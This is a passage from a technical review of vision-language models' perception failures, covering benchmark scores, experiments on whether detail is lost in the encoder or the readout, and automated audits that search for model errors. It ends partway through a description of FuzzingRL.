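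Averaged over the 18 models, high effort added 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions, 13.1 on spatial reasoning, such as working out which object is in front of another, 2.0 on arrows and pointers, and 1.9 on counting objects. Spatial questions may have gained more than those about arrows or counting because they require more reasoning after the model has seen the objects.

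Removing reasoning altogether does lower scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no reasoning, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. A little reasoning may be enough for the model to use what it has extracted from the image, while more adds nothing if the detail is missing or wrong.

### BlindTest and BabyVision in 2026

The older tests give a less consistent picture. In the model card for its Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, Alibaba's AI group Qwen reports scores on both BlindTest (under the name VlmsAreBlind) and BabyVision:

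| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision, only or lower figure | BabyVision, higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.8 | 20.9 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5 | 18.6 | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5 | 22.2 | |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.7 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.0 | 29.6 | 38.4 |

The higher BabyVision figures probably come from runs in which the model could write and execute code, which is how Alibaba Cloud explains a BabyVision score in a post about one of its models. If so, access to code raises the score by 6 to 10 points. The card gives only one BlindTest figure for each model, with no separate score for runs with tools.

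A score of 97 is far above the 77.84% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of BlindTest's four main models in 2024. It suggests that the Qwen3.5 models get most of the drawings right, but they could still be weak on a particular task. With eight equally weighted tasks, a model that scored 100% on seven and 76% on the eighth would average 97%.

BabyVision was still hard for models when Qwen published its model card. Even the higher figures on the card are below the 49.7% that Chen and colleagues had measured a month earlier for Gemini 3 Pro Preview at its highest reasoning effort, and that model scored far below adults. A 2026 model's score on MMVP would be harder to interpret than these BabyVision scores, because MMVP's photographs come from well-known public collections and its questions date from January 2024.

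### Letting the model inspect the image

*ResVision* (2026), a November paper, introduces a method that changes how software resizes an image and lets the model inspect parts of it without losing the context. It compares the method with direct answers on BabyVision, averaging four models over three runs:

| Type of question | Direct answer | With ResVision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar patterns apart | 42.3% | 78.1% | 35.8 points |
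| Recognising visual patterns | 64.1% | 90.4% | 26.3 points |
| Understanding space | 39.7% | 68.1% | 28.5 points |
| Tracking lines | 40.0% | 50.7% | 10.7 points |

The average, weighted by the number of questions, rises from about 44% to 72%. The models stayed the same, so much of what looked like weak vision in the direct answers must come from how the image reached them or how they examined it. Tracking improved least, and it was the only family of tasks in which extra training did not help the small model that Chen and colleagues tested. A closer view shows a line more clearly, but the model still has to follow the right one through every crossing.

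Drawing on the image can help too. In *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration*, Kim, Shimose and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for ways to alter BlindTest images so that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, would answer more accurately. The agent proposed an idea in words, turned it into code, tried it on 30 images from a task and used the errors to choose the next idea. The alterations it found improved accuracy, but those that worked for one model rarely gave consistent gains on another. This suggests that they did more than make the pictures clearer, which should have helped most models. Some of the agent's tools call separate object detectors, and when the agent uses one, the detector is partly responsible for a right answer.

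Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives current models code and image tools for 161 questions about scientific images, and runs every question three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%), so more inspection does not always lead to better answers. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. The questions are about what the images show as scientific evidence, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a low-level failure.

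### Counting one kind of shape

Newly generated drawings remove the risk that a model has already seen the test. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, generated 200 scenes with 5 to 47 outlined shapes each and asked models to count one kind, such as parallelograms or circles. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, counted correctly in 72.0% of the scenes. It correctly counted the total number of shapes in 96.5% of the scenes. When shown a single cropped shape and asked whether it belonged to the kind in question, it was right 95.9% of the time.

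They conclude that most of the counting errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes, and that the model loses track of which shapes it has counted. These percentages do not establish that. If a model misjudged 4.1% of shapes and its errors were independent, it would judge every shape correctly in about 45% of scenes with 19 shapes, the average number (0.959¹⁹ = 45%). Misread shapes could therefore account for more errors than Claude made. This estimate is rough, because most of the cropped shapes probably belonged to the kind in question, and Claude may be better at recognizing when a shape does not. The task also requires some reasoning, because its rules count a square as a rectangle, a parallelogram and a trapezium.

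A second experiment gives better evidence that the models lose track of shapes while counting. The researchers printed a number above every shape and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by about 17 for GPT-5.4 mini and a mid-sized Qwen3-VL model. Shading the shapes added only 1.7 points on average across the five models, and grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1, so adding marks does not by itself raise accuracy much. Numbers make it easier to refer to each shape and to avoid counting it twice. Claude still miscounted about 22% of the numbered scenes, so losing track probably explains only part of its errors.

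Claude compared sizes less accurately when the difference was small. In scenes where a scale factor between 0.10 and 0.95 set each shape's size, it ordered 99.8% of pairs correctly when the factors differed by at least 0.20, but 82.2% when they differed by 0.05 to 0.10. It was much worse at reading clocks. On dials with tick marks but no numerals, only 10.6% of the times it stated were within five minutes of the correct time. GPT-5.4 mini reached 90.3%, although it gave no time for about a third of the clocks. A weakness in one current model is therefore not necessarily shared by the others.

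### Why the scores have risen

Models may score higher because they perceive images better, because they were trained on similar images or on the test itself, or because they now use tools. Only the effect of tools is easy to isolate, by running the same model with and without them.

Training on similar drawings plausibly explains part of the rise in BlindTest scores. A program can generate any number of crossing lines and overlapping circles along with the right answers, whereas people had to find and annotate the pictures in BabyVision. From Qwen3-VL-235B to Qwen3.5-27B, the error rate on BlindTest fell by 85%, from 20.5% to 3.1%. On BabyVision, going by the lower figure, it fell by 16%, from 77.8% to 65.2%. Targeted training would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement that appears first on easier tasks. Testing the models on new drawings with different shapes, textures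 and layouts would help distinguish the two explanations.

Memorisation is a risk for BabyVision as well, because Chen and colleagues took its images from the web and then published the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* is better protected, because its questions were new in mid-2026 and Kelly and colleagues have released only 112 of them, keeping 432 private. Models rank almost the same on the public questions as on the full set (correlation 0.97). If later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation will be the likely reason.

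Scores on the exam have already risen in a way that neither memorised answers nor tools can readily explain. At high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3 Flash achieved clean sweeps on 12.4% of the vision families, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 29.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 42.0%. Kelly and colleagues used none of the three to select difficult questions, but their panel included two closely related Gemini 3.1 models, which may have made Gemini 3 Flash's score somewhat low. The rise from 3.6 to 3.8 is harder to explain by question selection.

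Even when questions are kept private, models may have been trained on the same kinds of task. The exam grew out of failures that had spread on social media, so AI companies could have seen them and trained their models to avoid them. Such training might improve perception in general, or only performance on familiar kinds of question. The variants cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they test the same skill as their seeds. A better test would use a visual task that neither the exam nor earlier benchmarks had made popular.

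## Experiments on where in the model the visual detail is lost

Two main accounts could explain why a VLM reports that two separate circles touch. The encoder account is that the vision encoder discarded the gap between them. The readout account is that the encoder preserved the gap but the language model failed to use it.

Researchers can test these accounts by changing one component at a time. If the encoder discards a detail, only a better encoder should help. If the failure lies in the readout, a simple classifier should find the detail in the encoder's output, and a different way of reading that output should raise the score. These tests require access to a model's internals, so researchers run them on open models, mostly versions of LLaVA. The results provide little direct evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini.

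### Patterns that are hard for both CLIP and VLMs

If the encoder loses the visual detail, a VLM built on CLIP should do badly on the same visual patterns as CLIP. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tests this by calculating, across its nine visual patterns, the correlation between CLIP's score at matching images with descriptions and a VLM's score on the MMVP questions. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

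The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-type encoders. It was 0.79 for Bard, 0.72 for Gemini and only 0.31 for GPT-4V.

With only nine patterns, the usual approximation gives a wide 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71, from about 0.1 to 0.9. Differences in difficulty between patterns could also produce these results. If questions about colour are easier than questions about direction, almost any two models will tend to do well and badly on the same patterns. Bard and Gemini correlated with CLIP slightly more strongly than InstructBLIP did, although the paper does not identify either as CLIP-based. The paper suggests that CLIP's limitations may affect these closed models too, but the correlations cannot separate that explanation from general difficulty.

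### Mixing in features from DINOv2

Changing the encoder is a stronger test. *Eyes Wide Shut?* describes versions of LLaVA trained with features from both CLIP and DINOv2, a method the paper calls mixture of features.

In the additive version, the two encoders' outputs for each patch are combined before they reach the projector:

mixed features = (1 − s) × CLIP features + s × DINOv2 features

Here s is DINOv2's share. The table gives pair accuracy on MMVP and the score on a separate instruction-following benchmark.

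| DINOv2's share | MMVP pairs | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

DINOv2 alone scored higher on MMVP than CLIP alone. A mixture of the two scored highest, at 18.7%, but this is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Instruction following also got worse with every increase in DINOv2's share. CLIP is trained with captions, which probably makes its features easier for a language model to use.

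Adding features also loses information, because different pairs of encoder outputs can have the same sum. For example, 3 and 5 add up to 8, as do 4 and 4. The interleaved version avoids this by giving each encoder its own projector and keeping both outputs. The language model receives the CLIP and DINOv2 tokens for one patch, then those for the next, and so on.

Interleaving raised the original LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%, and its instruction-following score rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.8. Interleaving also doubled the number of visual tokens from 256 to 512, but the extra tokens probably didn't cause the gain, because a CLIP-only version with 576 tokens scored 6.0%.

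For LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs out of 150. But this time the instruction-following score fell from 84.7 to 81.8, and accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 61.3% to 58.7%.

MMVP favours DINOv2 because the search kept only pairs that DINOv2 embeds as different. The researchers therefore also tried MAE, another encoder trained on images alone, which was not used to choose the pairs. At the lower of two image resolutions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.3% with MAE and 28.0% with DINOv2, a difference of one pair. This makes it unlikely that the selection of pairs explains the whole gain, though the gain with MAE was only four pairs.

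These results show that a second encoder supplies something useful, but CLIP may not have discarded the visual detail. DINOv2 may present the same detail in a form that is easier to use.

### Retraining CLIP to preserve more detail

*un²CLIP* changes CLIP itself, starting from unCLIP, a model that generates images from CLIP embeddings. If an embedding does not record which way a dog faces, the dog in the generated image may face either way, so the generated images show what the embedding leaves out.

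The researchers used the generator to train the encoder. They added random noise ε to an image x and had the generator predict that noise from the noisy image and the embedding E(x). The training loss is the average of

‖ε − G(noisy image, noise level, E(x))‖²

where G is the generator's prediction. An embedding with more detail about the original image makes the noise easier to identify. Training adjusted only the encoder and kept the generator fixed, which encouraged the new embeddings to stay in a form that CLIP's text encoder could still match. The method needs images but no captions.

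Retraining raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at the lower resolution from 19.3% to 32.6% on MMVP-VLM. With a retrained encoder, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved from 24.7% to 31.3% on MMVP and gained 2.5 to 4.3 points on the three parts of CV-Bench, whose questions do not come from CLIP-blind pairs. The researchers used LLaVA's standard training and changed only the encoder, so these gains are consistent with visual detail being lost in the encoder.

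Orientation did not improve; the same CLIP model matched two of the 15 orientation pairs before retraining and none afterwards. Yet in one of the paper's examples, the generator drew an object facing the correct way only when it used the retrained encoder's embedding. The embedding may therefore contain the object's direction even though CLIP's text matching cannot use it, but one example is weak evidence.

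Another experiment suggests that the form of the information matters, since better reconstruction of the image did not lead to better answers. When the researchers trained the generator along with the encoder, the loss fell slightly further, to 0.3376 instead of 0.3378, but accuracy on MMVP-VLM was 27.4% instead of 32.6%. They attribute the lower accuracy to embeddings drifting away from the space shared with the text encoder.

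### A proof about whole-image embeddings

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the format of CLIP's embeddings is at fault, in which case retraining cannot fix the model. Their proof assumes that each image and each text becomes a single vector of length 1, that vectors are compared only by cosine similarity, and that ideal encoders place every vector as well as possible. It considers a small world of distinct objects whose vectors add up to roughly zero, with no more objects than the space has dimensions.

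The argument about colours runs as follows:

1. An image of a car and a ball should be similar to images of a car and images of a ball, and dissimilar to images of other objects. Under the assumptions, the vector that does this best points in the direction of car + ball.
2. A red car should still be more similar to other cars than to other objects. Its vector is therefore the car vector, slightly shortened, plus a small amount of the vector for the word "red", or (1 − δ)car + p·red.
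3. Suppose that red is equally typical of cars and balls, and so is black. Then p is the same for both objects, as is the corresponding amount q for black.
4. The vector for a red car and a black ball therefore points in the direction of (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p·red + q·black. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, so the two images have the same embedding.

Matching colours to the right objects is an example of attribute binding. Kang and colleagues derive similar contradictions for location and negation. For negation, they argue that the vector for "not a car" must be the exact opposite of the vector for "a car". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a car" and "not a ball" are only as similar as "a car" and "a ball". They should be more similar, because both describe almost everything in the world. If these arguments hold, a model that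 represents basic content this way cannot also represent any one of attribute binding, location or negation correctly.

The conclusion depends heavily on step 1. The paper's stated condition for basic content requires only that an image of a car and a ball be more similar to "car" than to the name of an absent object. Many vectors satisfy this, but the proof uses only the one that maximises the similarities. As an invented example, suppose the car is (1, 0, 0) and the ball is (0, 1, 0). The two colour arrangements could then point in the directions (1, 1, 0.1) and (1, 1, −0.1). Both are much closer to the car and the ball than to an object at (0, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the difference between them is small but not zero. The proof is better support for the claim that CLIP leaves little room for such details than for the claim that they must vanish.

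It also applies only to whole-image embeddings, whereas LLaVA receives an embedding for every patch. Kang and colleagues propose a fix that also uses the patch embeddings. It leaves CLIP unchanged, compares every patch with every piece of the caption, and feeds the resulting grid of similarities to a small network trained on about 20,000 examples. On What'sUp, a set of photographs showing objects in different spatial relations, the fix raised accuracy at choosing among four captions from 30.5% to 63.7%. The patch embeddings must therefore contain a good deal of information about position that CLIP's usual comparison misses.

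### Probes on circles and crossing lines

A linear probe tests directly whether an encoder's output contains a detail. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion. One has a CLIP-type encoder and the other uses SigLIP.

The researchers averaged all the patch embeddings of each image into one vector and trained a logistic regression on these vectors. This classifier multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results to choose an answer. They used 8,880 new drawings to train it for the two-circle task and 4,410 for counting line crossings, and tested it on separate drawings. They repeated the experiment with the projector's output vectors, which the language model receives as input.

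| | Two circles | Line crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |
| Probe before the projector | 99.8% to 100% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Probe after the projector | 99.7% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Complete VLM | 73.2% to 83.6% | 33.1% to 37.8% |

Each range covers the two models. On line crossings, the complete VLMs did little or no better than guessing, although the information they needed had reached the language model almost intact. Loss of detail in the encoder therefore cannot explain these errors.

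The result also shows why high cosine similarity is a poor test of whether information is missing. Suppose the second entry of an embedding is positive if two circles overlap and negative if they don't. The embeddings (100, 1) and (100, −1) would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9998, yet a classifier that uses only the sign of the second entry would separate them perfectly. Cosine similarity gives the most weight to large entries, but a probe can learn to ignore them.

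A successful probe shows that the answer can be extracted from the embeddings, but not that the VLM's training taught the language model to extract it. The probe learned one narrow task from thousands of labelled drawings, while the VLM had to answer without such training. Training the VLM on the same drawings would make the comparison fairer. The researchers tried training Bunny on the two-circle task, but the result was inconclusive because the model fitted its training images almost perfectly and still failed on the benchmark.

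A probe may also rely on a different cue from the one researchers have in mind. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe only on circles with very small gaps or overlaps, it was also perfect on circles with larger ones. A probe trained on the larger gaps and overlaps did poorly on the small ones, so it had probably learned something coarser than whether there was a gap. The first probe's success makes simple memorisation unlikely, but all the images were drawings of two circles. Neither task shows whether an encoder preserves which way a dog is facing in a photograph.

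Comparing language models of different sizes provides separate evidence. LLaVA-OneVision comes in several sizes that, according to the paper, share the same SigLIP encoder. In one series, the average BlindTest score rose from 18.8% with 0.5 billion parameters to 39.2% with 7 billion and 45.9% with 72 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 44.7% on naming the circled letter and from 20.4% to 87.1% on nested squares.

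The larger language model did not improve scores on every task. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 20% on overlapping circles, the same as guessing, and 9.0% on grids, compared with 21.0% for the 7-billion version. If training adjusted the encoders along with the language models, the encoders may no longer have been identical.

### Reading the same encoder in a different way

Li and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing CLIP with three VLMs built on its frozen vision encoder. They gave the VLMs the same captions as CLIP, asked whether each caption described the image, and used the probability of "Yes" as the matching score. On MMVP questions rewritten as captions, CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs, Phi-3-V 30.7%, LLaVA-1.5-7B 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V 50.0%.

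On the What'sUp photographs of one object to the left or right of another, LLaVA got 93.2% of the pairs right and CLIP got 1.9%. Unlike the probes, LLaVA was not specially trained on these pictures, so the information was in a form that an ordinary VLM could use.

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues changed parts of both designs and repeated the left-right test:

| Model | Pairs right |
|---|---|
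| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP trained further on LLaVA's data | 1.9% |
| The same, with captions that swap left and right as wrong examples | 1.0% |
| CLIP with patch embeddings | 9.7% |
| The same, with information about each patch's position | 22.3% |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 10.7% |
| LLaVA, retrained by the researchers | 68.9% |
| LLaVA with only a whole-image embedding | 8.7% |

Neither more data nor a stronger text encoder helped. LLaVA lost almost all its ability when it received a single vector for the whole image. Patch embeddings and their positions therefore matter, but even with both, CLIP still scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

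Giving the model the question accounted for much of the remaining difference. The researchers converted LLaVA into an embedding model, which turns an image and a question into one vector and picks a caption by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. It got 95.1% of the pairs right with the question and none without it. The question allows the model to give more weight to the relevant patches.

This experiment also narrows the scope of the proof by Kang and colleagues. A single vector compared by cosine similarity can capture left and right if it is computed for a particular question, but CLIP has to compute one image embedding that serves every possible question.

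Results on MMVP are more mixed than on What'sUp. Even LLaMA-3-V failed half of the pairs, and the encoder may have discarded the details that those pairs depend on. But models could still get some of them right by making better use of the encoder's output. Li and colleagues found that a decoding method that makes LLaVA-1.5-7B rely more on the image raised performance by 6%, about as much as interleaving DINOv2 features. The decoding method left the encoder unchanged, so a similar gain from adding DINOv2 does not prove that CLIP lacked the information.

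### Difficulty in translating between vision and language

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They argue that vision and language models organise their representations of the world differently, so translating between their embeddings is hard even if each model has learned what it needs.

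They compared photographs from COCO with their captions. Two photographs of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire, had a similarity of 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Across the dataset, the typical mismatch between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times as large as the mismatch between two text models.

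The paper also tests analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Text models ranked the right answer among their top ten in over 75% of cases, compared with under 45% for vision models. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map from one set of embeddings to another exists only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. They conclude that no such map can link vision and language.

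That conclusion goes too far for VLMs. An analogy that holds in text but not in images rules out an exact linear map from text to images, but a VLM's projector maps from images to text. The mismatch in similarities rules out only linear maps that preserve distances. The BlindTest probes also worked as well after the projector as before it, so the projector did not destroy the information in those two tasks.

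A training experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a vision encoder that had learned only to classify images, and removed every example of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the image-text training data. The encoder could recognise these concepts and the language model already knew the words, but the VLM named the concept in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the image-text data included it. It described one pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust", which shows that much of the information needed to name it had reached the language model.

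This supports the main objection to drawing strong conclusions from probes, which is that a language model may receive a visual feature without having learned which words go with it. Here the model had not learned to connect the feature with an object's name, but the same could happen with a narrow gap if few training examples describe one.

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether misalignment is linked to known failures by training 37 LLaVA models whose vision encoders shared an architecture but were trained differently. They measured alignment by checking whether items that were close neighbours for the vision encoder were also neighbours for the language model. Models with better-aligned encoders tended to score higher on MMVP, BlindTest and two other benchmarks of common VLM failures. Alignment had almost no correlation with scores on two reasoning benchmarks.

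The reasoning benchmarks serve as a control, because a generally better encoder should have raised those scores too. That control would be weak if all 37 models scored near chance on them. The mixture-of-features results also fit poorly with the misalignment explanation. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so it should be harder to align with language than CLIP, yet LLaVA did better on MMVP with DINOv2 alone than with CLIP alone. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment may be only one of several causes, and that they have not shown that fixing it reduces the failures.

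### Which failures fit which account

The two-circle and line-crossing errors of small open models are readout failures. Accuracy at naming the circled letter rose so much with a larger language model that those errors are probably readout failures too, at least in part. This explanation is only an inference for GPT-4o and the other commercial models in BlindTest. They may use different encoders, and some software shrinks large images before the encoder receives them, so a detail could be lost even earlier.

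CLIP confuses left and right because it compares a single embedding of the whole image with a caption. This error affects image search and other systems that rely on the same comparison. It does not carry over to LLaVA, which uses the patch embeddings and solves most of the same pairs.

The failures on MMVP's photographs probably have both causes, since retraining or supplementing the encoder helps, and so does reading the original encoder's output differently. None of these changes brings accuracy close to human level, and the scores do not show which cause is behind each remaining error. The encoder itself may lose orientation, because CLIP models of every size did badly on it and retraining did not help. But those tests matched captions to whole-image embeddings, which can fail even when the patch embeddings contain the answer.

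Neither account clearly explains the failures at counting overlapping shapes and tracing lines. The BlindTest probes did not cover these tasks, and a much larger language model still did no better than guessing on overlapping circles. The tasks also require a model to keep track of what it has already counted or followed, so it could fail even if its encoder is good and its language model reads each part of the image correctly.

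Mirrored photographs would allow a cleaner test of orientation. Flipping a picture of a dog changes the direction it faces but leaves the breed, lawn and light the same, so researchers could easily produce thousands of labelled pairs. If a probe on the patch embeddings could not distinguish left-facing from right-facing dogs in photographs of dogs outside its training set, that would be good evidence that the encoder discards the direction. If the probe succeeded but the VLM failed on the same photographs, the problem would be in the readout.

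## What audits that begin with words have found

An audit that begins with words missed these failures only if it tested comparable models and reported other findings. Some of the published audit systems did not test VLMs.

### One search with and without examples

The most direct comparison is with MultiMon, which Tong and colleagues built in June 2023 to find failures of CLIP's text encoder. A program first searches a collection of captions for pairs that CLIP encodes as similar but a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, encodes as different, just as DINOv2 is used to check CLIP on images. GPT-4 then reads the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, describes general patterns in them, and writes 82 new caption pairs for each pattern. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. At that level, about 65% of pairs led image generators to draw at least one wrong picture.

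GPT-4 named 14 patterns from two collections, COCO's captions and SNLI, a set of sentences for research on logical inference.

| Pattern | How the two captions differ | New pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A car is stopping or not stopping | 100% |
| Quantifiers | Many apples or few | 98.7% |
| Temporal differences | A flower blooms now or will bloom | 96.2% |
| Swapped roles | A man teaches a woman or she teaches him | 91.5% |
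| Presence and absence | A sky with clouds or without | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | A cat on top of a car or underneath it | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | A slightly annoyed person or a furious one | 86.6% |
| Numerical differences | Two children playing or four | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | Words with similar meanings | 65.9% |
| Intensity | Light rain or a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | A man or a woman | 62.2% |
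| Actions and states | A car driving or parked | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Colour, size and other descriptions | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | Two senses of one word | 1.2% |

Tong and colleagues then gave GPT-4 much the same request without the caption pairs. This time it named only two of the 14 patterns, homonyms and subtle differences. It did not name spatial relations or numbers, the two patterns closest to low-level perception. New pairs written from its descriptions of homonyms and subtle differences succeeded 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, an average of 29.3%, compared with 71% across all 14 patterns in the table.

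Part of the gap between 29.3% and 71% comes from which patterns GPT-4 named. When it had the caption pairs, its descriptions of the same two patterns had an average success rate of only 43.9%. The success rate also depends heavily on which model writes the new pairs. For GPT-4's description of the quantifier problem, the rate was 98.7% when GPT-4 wrote the pairs, 65.8% when Anthropic's Claude did and 0% when GPT-3.5 did. A low rate can therefore result from poor examples even if the weakness exists, so the 12 missing patterns are stronger evidence than the 29.3% rate.

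Another control used random caption pairs as the examples. GPT-4 still produced plausible patterns from them, but only 20.5% of the resulting pairs made an image generator draw something wrong, compared with 80% for MultiMon. The examples therefore need to be real failures to help much. The choice of examples also limits what GPT-4 can find: it found numerical differences only with examples from SNLI, and temporal differences only with examples from COCO.

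This comparison concerns a text encoder and a language model from 2023. Newer language models have probably trained on papers about these failures, so they might name more of them unaided. Earlier benchmarks had already revealed some of the failures, showing that CLIP often ignores word order and that BERT, another text encoder, has trouble with negation. MultiMon also searches sentences rather than pictures. If CLIP confuses "a cat on top of a car" with "a cat underneath a car", an image generator may put the cat in the wrong place, but the confusion does not show whether a VLM can see where a cat is in a photograph.

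### Early audits of image models

In AdaVision, a system from December 2022, a person types a description such as "stop sign" and the software uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from a collection of five billion web images. The person marks the tested model's output on some of these images as right or wrong, and the software looks for more images like the failures. The software also prompts GPT-3 for further descriptions, for example by asking what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see.

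In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) had 40 people with machine-learning training try the paper's testing system for 15 to 20 minutes each. The participants tested an image classifier, Google's object detector and a captioning model. The classifier predicted a microwave from kitchen countertops and a cauldron from witch hats, even when the picture contained no microwave or cauldron. The detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered in snow, and the captioning model misidentified oven mitts and musical instruments held near the mouth.

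For six kinds of object, the classifier failed on 28.5% of new images matching the descriptions found with AdaVision, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photographs of the same objects. The study's rules excluded most low-level errors. The classifier passed if the object it named was anywhere in the picture, and the detector passed if it found at least one bicycle in a group. Gao and colleagues told the people testing captions to ignore mistakes in number and colour and to record only seriously misleading errors about objects and actions, so a caption with three children instead of two was acceptable. The results therefore don't show whether a search of this kind would have found counting errors.

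Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, generate images before forming a hypothesis. An image generator makes many pictures of a fly, for example, and a classifier labels them. A captioning model then describes the misclassified pictures, and the generator makes new pictures from those captions to test whether the error becomes more common. The label used to generate each picture is treated as the correct answer, so nobody has to judge the results by eye.

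Adding "it is on a flower" to the description raised the classifier's rate of mistaking flies for bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%, or about 500-fold. A green background made it more likely to label a Persian cat as a snow leopard, and a net made it more likely to label a crayfish as a chainlink fence. In each case, the surroundings caused the classifier to misidentify the object. The test could not record errors about where the object was or which way it faced.

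A more recent method gives similar descriptions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) groups a classifier's test images by their embeddings and has GPT-5 mini describe each group. The descriptions mostly concern surroundings, partly because the method subtracts each class's average embedding to shift the emphasis away from the main object.

### A questioner that learns from another model's mistakes

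Later systems test VLMs directly. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (April 2026), Jain, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one VLM to ask questions that another VLM answers wrongly. The questioner writes its own questions about a COCO photograph, without being given a list of suspected weaknesses. A third model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, checks each question and answer during training.

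The reward for a question is

a × (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

where a and b are fixed weights. V is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the image, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. An invalid question therefore costs b, a valid question with a correct answer earns nothing, and a valid question with a wrong answer earns a × (d₁ + d₂).

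The two d terms reward variety. d₁ is high when the question differs in meaning from questions the model previously got wrong about the same image. d₂ is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions on record that begin with the same two words. For example, d₂ is 1 for a question with a new opening and 0.1 for one that begins with "How many" if nine earlier questions did too.

The main experiment used copies of the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. The target gave wrong answers to 47.6% of the valid questions from the trained questioner, compared with 32.2% for the untrained questioner and 39.9% for the best rival method. Gemini 3 Flash scored these final results. Its judgments of whether an answer was wrong matched human judgments in 75% of a sample of 1,200, so the exact rates are uncertain.

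Jain and colleagues also report that their method's questions tested 126 distinct skills, against 109 for the best baseline, leaving out skills with 20 or fewer questions. Their conclusion presents this as 16% more failures, but a skill counts even if the target answered most of its questions correctly. That baseline was the untrained questioner, so training added variety to an already long list of skills.

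They list 11 skills that only the trained questioners tested:

- **Closest to low-level perception:** adjacency relations, connector connectivity, attachment detection and continuity detection.
- **Other skills:** hierarchical reasoning, pattern matching, part comparison, trajectory reasoning, damage detection, anatomical localization and roadway recognition.

Jain and colleagues measured error rates of 51.4% for adjacency and 54.6% for connectors. Continuity and trajectory appeared only in a version of the questioner that was first trained on questions from existing benchmarks, including MMVP, so that version already drew on earlier findings.

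Language models grouped the questions into skills and named them, and these names can be misleading. A larger questioner tested "intersection detection", which Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 67.4% of the time and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B failed 16.3% of the time. In photographs of streets, this may well mean detecting road junctions rather than crossing lines like those in BlindTest.

Many of the questions also involve more than perception. One question is which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. A model must find three kinds of object and combine two directions to answer, so a wrong answer does not show that it misperceived any one position.

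Counting failures were easy for this method to find. When Jain and colleagues removed both variety terms from the reward, the failure rate rose to 66.7% and the questioner settled on a few kinds of question, such as repeated "How many" questions. In the full version, quantity was among the weaknesses the questioner exploited most heavily early in training, while spatial reasoning caused errors throughout.

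### A fixed list of topics with many wordings

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, March 2026) also trains a questioner on a target model's mistakes, but people choose the topics in advance. The paper lists 24 abilities, including position and orientation, relative position, occlusion, and counting. Eight further instructions set the style of the question, such as adding a negation, a misleading hint or a hypothetical change. The name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many varied inputs.

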